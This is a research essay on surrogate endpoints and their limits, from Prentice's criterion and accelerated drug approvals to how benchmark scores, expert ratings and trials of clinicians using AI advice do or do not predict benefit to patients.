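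Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but it would be a poor choice for drugs that lower cholesterol. He also considered breast screening, where researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women outside it almost never die of the disease, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened.

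Few surrogates can satisfy the criterion completely, because most treatments have more than one effect. Even a surrogate that appears to satisfy it may not cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the statistical model behind the criterion leaves out common causes, such as an underlying frailty that worsens both the surrogate and the outcome.

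### Checking a surrogate across many trials

Researchers now usually ask the more practical question of whether, across many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the effect on the surrogate along one axis and the effect on the outcome along the other. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

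*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer. One is pathological complete response, where a patient takes drugs before surgery and the surgeon then finds no cancer left. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of relapse and other serious events. Yet knowing how much a drug raised the complete response rate was almost no help in predicting how much it would reduce those events (R² across the trials was 0.03, with a confidence interval of 0 to 0.25).

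The other surrogate was survival without relapse after surgery in patients with HER2-positive breast cancer. R² was 0.85 across eight trials, although the analysis left out one outlying trial and the confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 1. A surrogate this good saves years of waiting, because it took about six years for a fifth of the patients to relapse or die, compared with about 13 years for a fifth to die.

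A complete response can predict a patient's survival without predicting a drug's effect on survival, because patients with less dangerous cancers tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they take. Doctors may also act on the result by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer. If it works, those patients may catch up, and a drug that produces fewer complete responses could lead to the same survival as one that produces more. Buyse and colleagues consider this feedback arguably the most important reason that such surrogates fail, and it can invalidate even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion.

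The relation between an early measure and the final outcome can also weaken over time. In ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, the R² between treatment effects on progression-free survival (survival without the cancer growing) and on overall survival was 0.98. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link this kind of decline to the growing number of effective treatments available once the cancer starts growing again. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) still describes progression-free survival as highly predictive in colorectal cancer, which fits the early trials better than the later analysis.

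A high R² therefore justifies using a surrogate only for treatments similar to those in the trials that produced it. A drug with a new mechanism may have side effects that those trials could not reveal. For example, in a trial that DeMets describes, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% in women with osteoporosis, yet women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those who did not. Other osteoporosis drugs strengthen bone as they make it denser, and in December 2025 the FDA formally qualified bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials. The effort to assemble the evidence had begun in 2013, even though drug trials had been measuring bone density for decades.

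An AI system may differ from the one it replaces as much as fluoride differs from other osteoporosis drugs. Suppose that, among several older alert systems, those that shortened the time to antibiotics more also saved more lives. A new system might shorten that time just as much by flagging many patients who do not have an infection. An estimate of its benefit based on the older systems would then be too high.

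### What became of drugs approved on surrogates

Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports a study of 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for which companies had had more than five years to confirm a benefit. Only 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit, but 63% had gained regular approval. The FDA or the companies had withdrawn 22%, and trials were still running for the other 15%.

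About 20 of the 46 uses had shown a benefit and 29 had regular approval, so at least nine had gained regular approval without showing a benefit. The remaining drugs may still help patients, because some trials were unfinished and others had measured a surrogate again. The FDA relied on overall survival in 40% of all 48 conversions to regular approval by 2023, which included more recent uses. In most of the rest, it relied on how long patients lived without their cancer growing, or on whether tumours shrank.

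Drugs for other diseases have a similar record. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* summarises a 2025 study of 50 products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. Nineteen had gained regular approval, nine of them based on patient outcomes and ten on surrogates. In seven cases, the surrogate or other endpoint was the same one that had supported the original approval. Three products had left the market, and 28 were still waiting for regular approval. Many surrogates for chronic diseases have never been checked across trials. Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review that looked for such checks on 37 of them and found none for 22. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations.

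Supporters of surrogates answer that waiting also leads to deaths. If a drug would prevent 500 deaths a year, and a trial that counts deaths takes seven years longer than one that uses a surrogate, the delay leads to 3,500 preventable deaths. The Institute for Progress adds that long trials discourage companies from working on slowly progressing diseases at all. It cites an estimate that cutting a year from a drug's time to market raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

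Surrogates have also worked well. Drugs that keep the amount of HIV in the blood very low also keep people from developing AIDS, so trials of new HIV drugs do not have to wait for participants to fall ill. Blood pressure is an accepted surrogate for stroke. But success depends on the exact measure. In an early HIV trial that DeMets describes, didanosine had a better effect than its rival on patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, but the two groups progressed to AIDS or death at almost the same rate.

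The argument from delay is sound when the surrogate has a good record with similar treatments. If the drug is as likely to cause 500 deaths a year as to prevent them, early approval saves nobody on average. Approving such a drug early can still make sense for patients with no alternative, provided that the confirmatory trial happens. Edward Cliff, who led the cancer study, warned that the FDA loses much of its power to insist on further trials once it has granted regular approval. A hospital that adopts an AI tool on early results has a similar problem, because once every ward has the tool, there is no comparison group without it.

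### Combining several short-term measures

A single surrogate can miss part of a treatment's effect, so economists have developed ways to use several at once. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) assumes that researchers have two datasets. One comes from an experiment that recorded people's treatment and short-term results but not their long-term outcomes. The other consists of older records that contain short-term results and long-term outcomes but do not show who received the treatment.

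Researchers first use the older records to predict the long-term outcome, Y, from the short-term results, S, and people's background characteristics, X. This prediction is the surrogate index:

index = E[Y | S, X],

where E stands for the average. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. If older records link each mathematics point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of finishing school, and each reading point to a rise of one, the estimated effect on finishing school is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or four percentage points.

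The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The comparison between treated and untreated people must be free of confounding, which randomisation ensures. The short-term measures together must satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relation between short-term results and the long-term outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in the older records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. The two sets of data cannot show whether these assumptions hold, because they don't record both the treatment and the long-term outcome for anyone.

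Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California job training programme with nine years of follow-up. They hid the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three others. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to come close to the true nine-year effect. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty due to chance, was 35% smaller than with the real long-term outcomes, because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the programme.

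The method has performed less well in other tests. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied it to nine randomised trials in poorer countries, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the trials had not measured every route by which the treatments worked. The researchers did not find that the bias depended on how well the index predicted outcomes in the older records, so a good prediction score did not guarantee a good estimate. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used experiments at Netflix and found that decisions based on two weeks of data identified 65% of the effects that two months of direct measurement detected.

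Comparability fails most easily when the new treatment changes what a short-term measure means. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of their paper, use the example of advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a misleading headline can attract clicks from people who will never buy anything. Also measuring how long people stay on the website would catch some of these clicks. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) similarly warns that, in online services, an index built from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on how items are ranked.

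The same could happen with an AI system that reads mammograms. A hospital could build an index that predicts deaths from tumour size, spread to the lymph nodes and interval cancers, using records of women whose scans only radiologists had read. If the AI system finds more small tumours that would never have become dangerous, average tumour size will fall and the index will predict fewer deaths, even though finding those tumours saves no lives. An index drawn from trials of other AI readers would be safer, but few such trials have run long enough to count deaths.

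### A forecaster's record on short-range questions

Some decisions depend on a forecast, such as whether a disease will spread or whether a policy will still be working in ten years. People can't wait ten years to find out which forecaster to trust, so they look at how well each one has predicted events a few weeks or months ahead. This short-range record is a surrogate for long-range accuracy. Prentice's criterion requires that, among forecasters with the same short-range record, knowing whether a forecast came from a person or a particular AI system does not help predict its long-range accuracy.

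In forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran in the early 2010s, the people who predicted world events best in one year tended to do so again in the next. But most of the questions resolved within about a year, so the results don't show how far ahead these people could forecast well. There is even less evidence about long-range forecasting by AI, because no large language model is old enough to have a ten-year record.

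Forecasters with nearly equal short-range scores can differ greatly in long-range accuracy. Suppose that each of many governments has a 2% chance of falling in any month. One forecaster knows this, while another always puts the chance at zero. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the government fell and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On one-month questions the first forecaster will average 0.0196 and the second 0.0200, and it would take hundreds of questions to tell them apart. Over ten years the chance that a government falls is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91%. On ten-year questions the first forecaster will average about 0.08 and the second about 0.91.

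An AI system could also score well on short-range questions through an ability that matters less over ten years. If it reads thousands of news reports a day, it may notice before anyone else that a vote is about to fail. That helps with next month's questions but is little evidence that it understands slower changes, such as an ageing population. A human forecaster with the same score may have reached it in another way, so the two could perform very differently on long-range questions.

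To validate short-range records as medicine validates surrogates, researchers would have to score many forecasters and AI systems on both short-range and long-range questions and check whether those that do better on one kind also do better on the other. For human forecasters, this means waiting years for the long-range questions to resolve. Developers could avoid that wait for AI by training models only on text written before, say, 2010 and asking them about the years since, but they would have to make sure the training data contained no later text. A model trained on so much less text might also be a poor guide to current systems, just as older drugs are a poor guide to one with a new mechanism.

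Until such results exist, adding questions with intermediate deadlines is more informative than using one-month questions alone. If a system's accuracy falls steeply between one month and one year, its monthly record is a weak reason to trust its forecasts for the next decade. If its accuracy holds up over three years, there is more reason to trust its ten-year forecasts, though this still assumes that the causes at work over three years will continue to matter over ten.

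## Benchmarks, simulated cases and expert ratings

The first evidence about a new medical AI system is usually its benchmark score, which developers can get in days. The score is a surrogate for benefit to patients, so it matters only if systems that score higher also help patients more.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

The strongest result of this kind appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft researchers tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which an LLM plays a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge each other's conclusions. Older comparisons of AI with doctors mostly used multiple-choice questions. Dominic King, who leads the team, said that AI has become very good at getting full marks on those, but that no patient had ever come to see him with "a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like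 a doctor*).

The team therefore built a benchmark, described in the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, in which the doctor or AI system has to ask for information. Each case begins with a short summary. A separate AI model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the record and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The doctor or system asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. The benchmark scores the diagnosis and adds up the cost of reaching it.

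The Science study used 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 more typical ones from the records of emergency patients admitted to hospital. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of the hard cases and generalist physicians on 36.1%. On the emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The "4 times" figure compares the system with doctors who scored 22% on the hard cases without being able to look anything up. Compared with doctors who had textbooks and the internet, as most doctors do, the system was 2.3 times as accurate.

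Chance cannot explain a gap this large. With 304 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the system's score on the hard set runs from about 79% to 87%. The scores also limit how often a doctor could have been right to overrule the system. MAI-DxO was wrong in about 17% of the hard cases, so the doctor could have been right and the system wrong in at most 17%. Even then, the system would have been right and the doctor wrong in another 64%. If the doctors worked on a fair sample of the cases, the odds favoured the system by at least 3.8 to 1 when only one of the two was right. On the emergency cases, the odds were at least 2.7 to 1. If these odds also held for real patients, a doctor would need very good grounds to overrule the system.

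### What a simulated case leaves out

Both sets include only patients who had an illness to diagnose. The journal's cases are difficult ones that someone eventually diagnosed, and the emergency cases exclude patients whom doctors sent home. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often MAI-DxO would suspect a serious illness in a person who does not have one.

Most patients do not have the rare disease a doctor is worried about. Suppose 10 patients in 10,000 have a disease and a system detects it in 8 of them. If the system also wrongly flags 2% of the other patients, it will raise about 200 false alarms, and only 8 of its roughly 208 warnings will be correct. A benchmark made up of only the 10 true cases would give this system a score of 80%.

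The simulation also starts from information that other doctors have already collected. Somebody noticed the swollen joint, decided to record it, and described it in medical language. A real patient may forget to mention a drug or may describe chest pain as indigestion. The gatekeeper cannot reveal a finding that nobody recorded. If the system orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper has to refuse or make up a result.

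The comparison with doctors is also limited. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams. A generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist, so the doctors' score of 36% does not represent the diagnostic accuracy a patient would get from a good hospital. The study did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. MAI-DxO's investigations cost less than the doctors' did, but these costs were estimates under benchmark conditions, and no hospital has yet achieved the savings.

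This is level 2 evidence on Fryback and Thornbury's scale, and it is better than most evidence at that level because the system had to choose its own questions. It is good evidence that MAI-DxO has the medical knowledge to solve such cases and can decide what to ask. A system that failed the same test would be a poor candidate for deference. But the test did not measure what happens when somebody other than a researcher supplies the information and decides what to do with the answer.

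### From 95% to 34%

Andrew Bean and colleagues studied that problem in a randomised experiment published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave members of the public medical scenarios written by physicians and asked them what condition the person in each scenario might have and what that person should do, such as stay at home or go to hospital. Some participants could consult an LLM, while a control group could not.

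Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. When the LLMs received the complete scenario in one message, they identified the condition in 95% of cases but the right course of action, which matters most to a sick person, in only 56%. Participants who consulted the LLMs got these right in only 34% and 44% of cases respectively, no better than the control group.

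To find out where the accuracy went, Raman and colleagues looked for assumptions that the benchmark made and real use did not satisfy. They write the difference between performance in use and performance on the benchmark as a sum,

performance in use − benchmark performance = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …,

where each Γ (the Greek letter gamma) is the change that comes from dropping one assumption. They then dropped the assumptions one at a time:

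- The benchmark used scenarios in physicians' words. When the LLMs instead received single messages in the participants' own words, their accuracy fell from 95% to 83%, a loss of 12 points.
- The benchmark supplied everything in one message. In real conversations, where information came out over several messages, accuracy fell from 83% to 64%, a loss of 19 points.
- The benchmark treated the LLM's answer as the final answer. When participants gave the final answer, accuracy fell from 64% to 34%, a loss of 30 points.

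Raman and colleagues call the first two "task assumptions". Researchers can test these using conversations alone, by checking whether the benchmark's messages and replies resemble those in real use. Raman and colleagues call the last an "outcome assumption", because testing it requires data on what people do after the conversation.

The exact split between wording and conversation depends on the order of the steps. If Raman and colleagues had started with conversations in physicians' words, the 12 and 19 might have been different, though they would still have added up to 31. Raman and colleagues also warn that the numbers come from one experiment and may not hold elsewhere. The participants worked through scenarios and were not ill, so even 34% is only a rough guide to how well sick people would do.

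A better benchmark could reveal the 31-point gap. If its designers collected patients' own messages and let the LLM ask follow-up questions, the LLM would score 64%, a more realistic figure than 95%. Developers could raise that score by training the model to ask better questions. MAI-DxO did well on cases where it had to request each finding, which suggests that such progress is possible.

No benchmark of this kind could capture the other 30 points, because it scores what the LLM writes, and in these cases the LLM had already written the right answer. Suppose one LLM lists the correct condition among six, while another names it alone and explains why it is urgent. A benchmark that checks whether the correct condition appears would give both full marks, but people might be much more likely to act on the second answer. Researchers could ask another AI model to play the user and make the final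 decision, but only by observing real people could they find out whether the simulated user decides the same way.

Even assuming that every participant who gave the right answer got it from the LLM, participants failed to adopt a correct answer in 30 of every 64 conversations that contained one. If they kept adopting correct answers at the same rate, an LLM that was right in every conversation would raise their score only to about 53%. A more persuasive LLM might raise it further, but people would also be more likely to believe it when it was wrong.

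Defenders of benchmarks can argue that medicine has little reason to distrust a method that has driven much of the progress in AI. Raman and colleagues answer that medicine differs from programming because developers can test code under much the same conditions in which it will be used, while medical advice has an effect only through people, whose behaviour varies between places and changes over time.

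Raman and colleagues propose testing in stages. The makers of a benchmark would publish a "BenchmarkCard" listing its assumptions, such as who wrote the questions and whether the AI makes the final decision. A hospital would compare the card with its own plans and collect a small sample of real conversations to test the task assumptions. It would then run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the outcome assumptions that mattered most. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such cards lead to better decisions. But a hospital could use the list of questions today, at almost no cost, to decide whether a published score is relevant to its patients.

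### Four judgments of the same consultations

Another assumption about outcomes is that people who like an AI system's advice make better decisions with it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers in the study had three-year diplomas and were not doctors. In many rural areas of Nigeria, people with this training are the only clinicians patients see.

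In each of the 660 patient visits, a health worker talked to and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many the physician had not chosen to test. The physician then compared the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

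Because of an error in the record system, physicians always saw the original plan first during the opening weeks. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used only the 491 later visits for the physicians' ratings, and had complete ratings for about 450 of them. They also asked academic doctors at a university and a teaching hospital to judge the notes of 59 patients, with two doctors reviewing each case. They chose these patients because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

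| Judge | Basis for the judgment | Finding about the LLM's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Their own consultations | It helped them provide better care in 95% of visits |
| Academic doctors | Written notes and test results for 59 patients | Share of plans with an error fell from 63% to 48% |
| On-site physicians | Their own examination of about 450 patients | Share of plans with an error fell from 64% to 63%, a change that chance could explain |
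| Laboratory tests | Blood and urine samples, with 354 to 575 patients for each condition | No significant increase in the number of cases found |

The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, their diagnoses in 41% and the tests they ordered in 33%. When they left the study, all 19 who answered the question said they would like to use the LLM in future. They reported an error by the LLM in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half said afterwards that it sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that the workers reported few errors because each report required a written explanation.

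The academic doctors also preferred the revised plans, judging them less harmful in about 38% of their reviews and the originals less harmful in 13%. The on-site physicians, rating plans for the same 59 patients, slightly favoured the originals, judging the revised plan less harmful 34% of the time and the original 41%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. How Abaluck and colleagues selected the patients does not explain why the physicians were less favourable, because choosing cases in which a physician had rated the original plan as very harmful should, if anything, have made the revised plan look better in the physicians' ratings.

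Across the larger group, the physicians found small improvements. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that left out needed instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The order in which physicians read the plans affected their preference more than the LLM's advice did. They were about seven points less likely to rate a plan as the less harmful one if they saw it first, and about three points more likely if it was made with the LLM's advice.

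The laboratory results were mixed too. The LLM's advice led health workers to order fewer malaria tests for patients who didn't have malaria. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia, only one of which was positive. About 11% of the screened patients had anaemia, so testing 27 of them at random would have found about three cases. One of the 15 added tests for urinary infection was positive, close to what random testing would have found. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions hardly changed.

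### Why the health workers did not filter the advice

People often defend imperfect AI advice by saying that a human will accept the good suggestions and reject the bad. Abaluck and colleagues told the health workers that the LLM might be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with. They then used GPT-5 to sort the LLM's suggestions by whether each would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's.

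The LLM suggested almost four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The health workers rejected most of the suggestions, and they adopted changes that brought the plan closer only slightly more often than those that moved it away (37% versus 34%).

The LLM's poor suggestions were partly due to missing information. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Newer LLMs may give better advice than one from early 2025. Better advice would help health workers even if they became no better at telling good suggestions from bad, but they would be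 no better protected against the errors that remained.

The study cannot establish which group of doctors was right. They disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to act on it, and the academic doctors expected this to prevent more harm than the on-site physicians expected. The academics had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the drugs. Following the patients for several years might have shown which group was right, but none of them received treatment based on the LLM's advice.

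### What agreement with experts can establish

All these ratings compare an AI system's advice with an expert's opinion. Such comparisons are often the only evidence available before the outcome is known, and they can be good enough to justify using a system. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which adding a physician to a public clinic improved patients' outcomes. If an LLM could make health workers' plans closely resemble physicians' plans, a clinic without a physician would have good reason to try it. Agreement with physicians would still be a surrogate for patients' outcomes. To meet Prentice's criterion, plans that matched physicians' plans equally well would have to be equally good for patients, whoever wrote them.

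Agreement with experts is a poor test of whether a system is better than they are, because every case in which it corrects them lowers its score. Suppose experts are right about 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a system agrees with them on 900. If the 100 disagreements are exactly the cases the experts got wrong, the system is right in all 1,000. If they are all cases the experts got right, the system makes 100 errors of its own and repeats the experts' 100, so it is right in only 800. In this example, 90% agreement is compatible with accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%. Ranking by agreement would also put a system that copied every expert answer, and so was right in 900 cases, above one that was right in all 1,000.

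The anaemia tests in Kano show that shared errors can be common. Of 449 patients, about 49 had anaemia. The health workers' original plans and the physicians' plans each left out the test for about 45 of them. An LLM that agreed perfectly with the physicians about whom to test would have missed more than nine-tenths of the cases. The choice of standard also changed the study's result. The LLM's advice appeared to reduce missed anaemia tests when Abaluck and colleagues treated the physicians' testing decisions as correct, but they found no significant reduction when they used the blood results.

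Asking more experts helps when their mistakes are independent, because one will often catch what another overlooked. It helps much less when they have the same training or read the same notes. The academic doctors in Kano could judge whether a plan suited the patient described in the notes, but they could not see what the health worker had failed to notice. The LLM could not see it either, so its advice could look sensible to them and still be wrong for the patient. If the nurse in Nevada had not seen or recorded the dialysis catheter, a reviewer reading the chart afterwards would probably have approved of the fluids. Korom and colleagues also had doctors rate the quality of care in Nairobi from records.

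Better notes can also raise ratings when the care itself hasn't changed. The health workers in Kano said the LLM improved their record-keeping in 95% of visits, and a reviewer may take a thorough note as a sign of a thorough examination. A hospital can guard against this by giving judges information that the AI system lacks, such as findings from a clinician's separate examination of the patient or the result of a test that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

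EconoTimes reports that in Microsoft's next study, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will interact with MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This will test the system on information that comes from patients. Where it disagrees with the physicians, the comparison alone won't show who was right. The researchers would have to follow those patients until further tests or the course of the illness settled the diagnosis. They would also need to follow a random sample of the patients on whom the system and the physicians agreed, to find any errors they share.

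## Experiments on experts deciding with and without AI advice

Psychologists tested expert judgment against simple formulas long before anyone compared doctors with AI systems. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a patient would recover from psychosis or a prisoner would break parole. The clinicians used their own judgment to weigh the facts, while the formula combined them in a fixed way. The formula did at least as well in all but one study.

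*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, combined the results of 136 studies in medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were clearly more accurate in nearly half of the studies and roughly equalled the experts in nearly half, while the experts were clearly more accurate in only eight. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and their advantage did not depend on how experienced the experts were. Grove and Meehl had suggested in 1996 that the experts did better in a few studies partly by chance and partly because they had information that the formulas had not received.

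### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes override a formula. For example, if a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore that prediction.

The test is the same as for overriding an AI system. The formula puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the professor will go, so a new fact justifies predicting that he will stay at home only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A freshly broken leg easily passes this test. Looking tired would fail if it were only twice as common among those who stay at home, because a tired professor would still have about an 82% chance of going. Meehl worried that clinicians treat too many facts like broken legs. Adam Hart's objection in Nevada was closer to a real broken leg, because doctors understand well why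 extra fluid is dangerous for a dialysis patient.

Experts' intuition is more reliable in some kinds of work than in others. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions within minutes, with radiologists, who rarely learn whether they were right.

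The same person can meet these conditions for one judgment and not for another. A nurse who gives too much fluid may hear it in the patient's lungs within hours. If she sends home a patient who dies of a missed infection a week later, she may never find out. Experts don't get the feedback they need when outcomes are slow, rare or disputed. A lack of good evidence for an AI system is therefore not enough reason to prefer a clinician's judgment, which may have no better support. An AI system also needs regular cues and recorded outcomes, but it can learn from outcomes that occurred years later and that the patients' doctors never heard about.

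### Correct and deliberately wrong advice

Meehl's studies compared experts with formulas. In most hospitals, however, a clinician sees the AI's advice and then decides, so researchers have tested what clinicians do when some of that advice is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Beside each scan, they saw a suggested rating. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating for about 80% of the scans with correct suggestions and 20% of those with wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists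 did so for 82% and 46%.

The radiologists read no scans without advice, so this gap includes the benefit of correct suggestions and overstates the harm from wrong ones. The 12 errors in 40 also far exceed the error rate of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Experience may protect doctors more fully on other tasks. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of eardrum images, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

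Teaching doctors about AI has not been enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

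Physicians given error-free AI suggestions averaged 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed suggestions averaged 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 20). Only half of the second group's cases came with flawed suggestions, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. All the physicians had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

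An AI system can also mislead experts by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided but only 39% when using the AI. The study was small, and the researchers chose unusually many cases that the AI got wrong.

Asking a colleague for a second opinion carries some of the same risk as asking an AI system. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

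### How much agreement with a wrong answer is automation bias

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as an AI system may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish such errors from those caused by the AI's advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only a random subset.

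When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% where it was hidden. About two-thirds of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, because the doctors and the AI made the same mistakes. The 17-point difference is an estimate of automation bias, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the assistant helped doctors list the correct diagnosis among their top three more often, in 75% of consultations rather than 62%. The company that makes the assistant took part in the study, and doctors working without the assistant could not look anything up.

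AI advice that sometimes misleads doctors can still reduce their mistakes overall. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases without advice, 90% when the AI's advice is correct and 40% when it is wrong. She makes fewer mistakes with the advice than without it if the advice is correct in more than 60% of cases. If it is correct in 95% of cases, she is right in 87.5% of them. But a hospital cannot learn how common real errors are from an experiment in which researchers insert the errors themselves.

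### Repairing weak advice about sepsis

Clinicians can also do better than simply accepting or rejecting advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The system finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Doctors had chosen those treatments, so the death rates may partly reflect how sick the patients already were.

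In the records of 6,928 patients, the researchers estimated that following the system would have led to better results overall than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely. Because doctors most want help with complex cases, the researchers wrote six from the records of complex patients and gave them to 228 American critical care physicians, who each handled four to six.

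The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating.

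| Advice shown | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Optimal if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice changed decision quality significantly compared with no advice. The nine-point gain from a single recommendation could be real or due to chance. Still, physicians who saw a recommendation did far better than they would have by following it.

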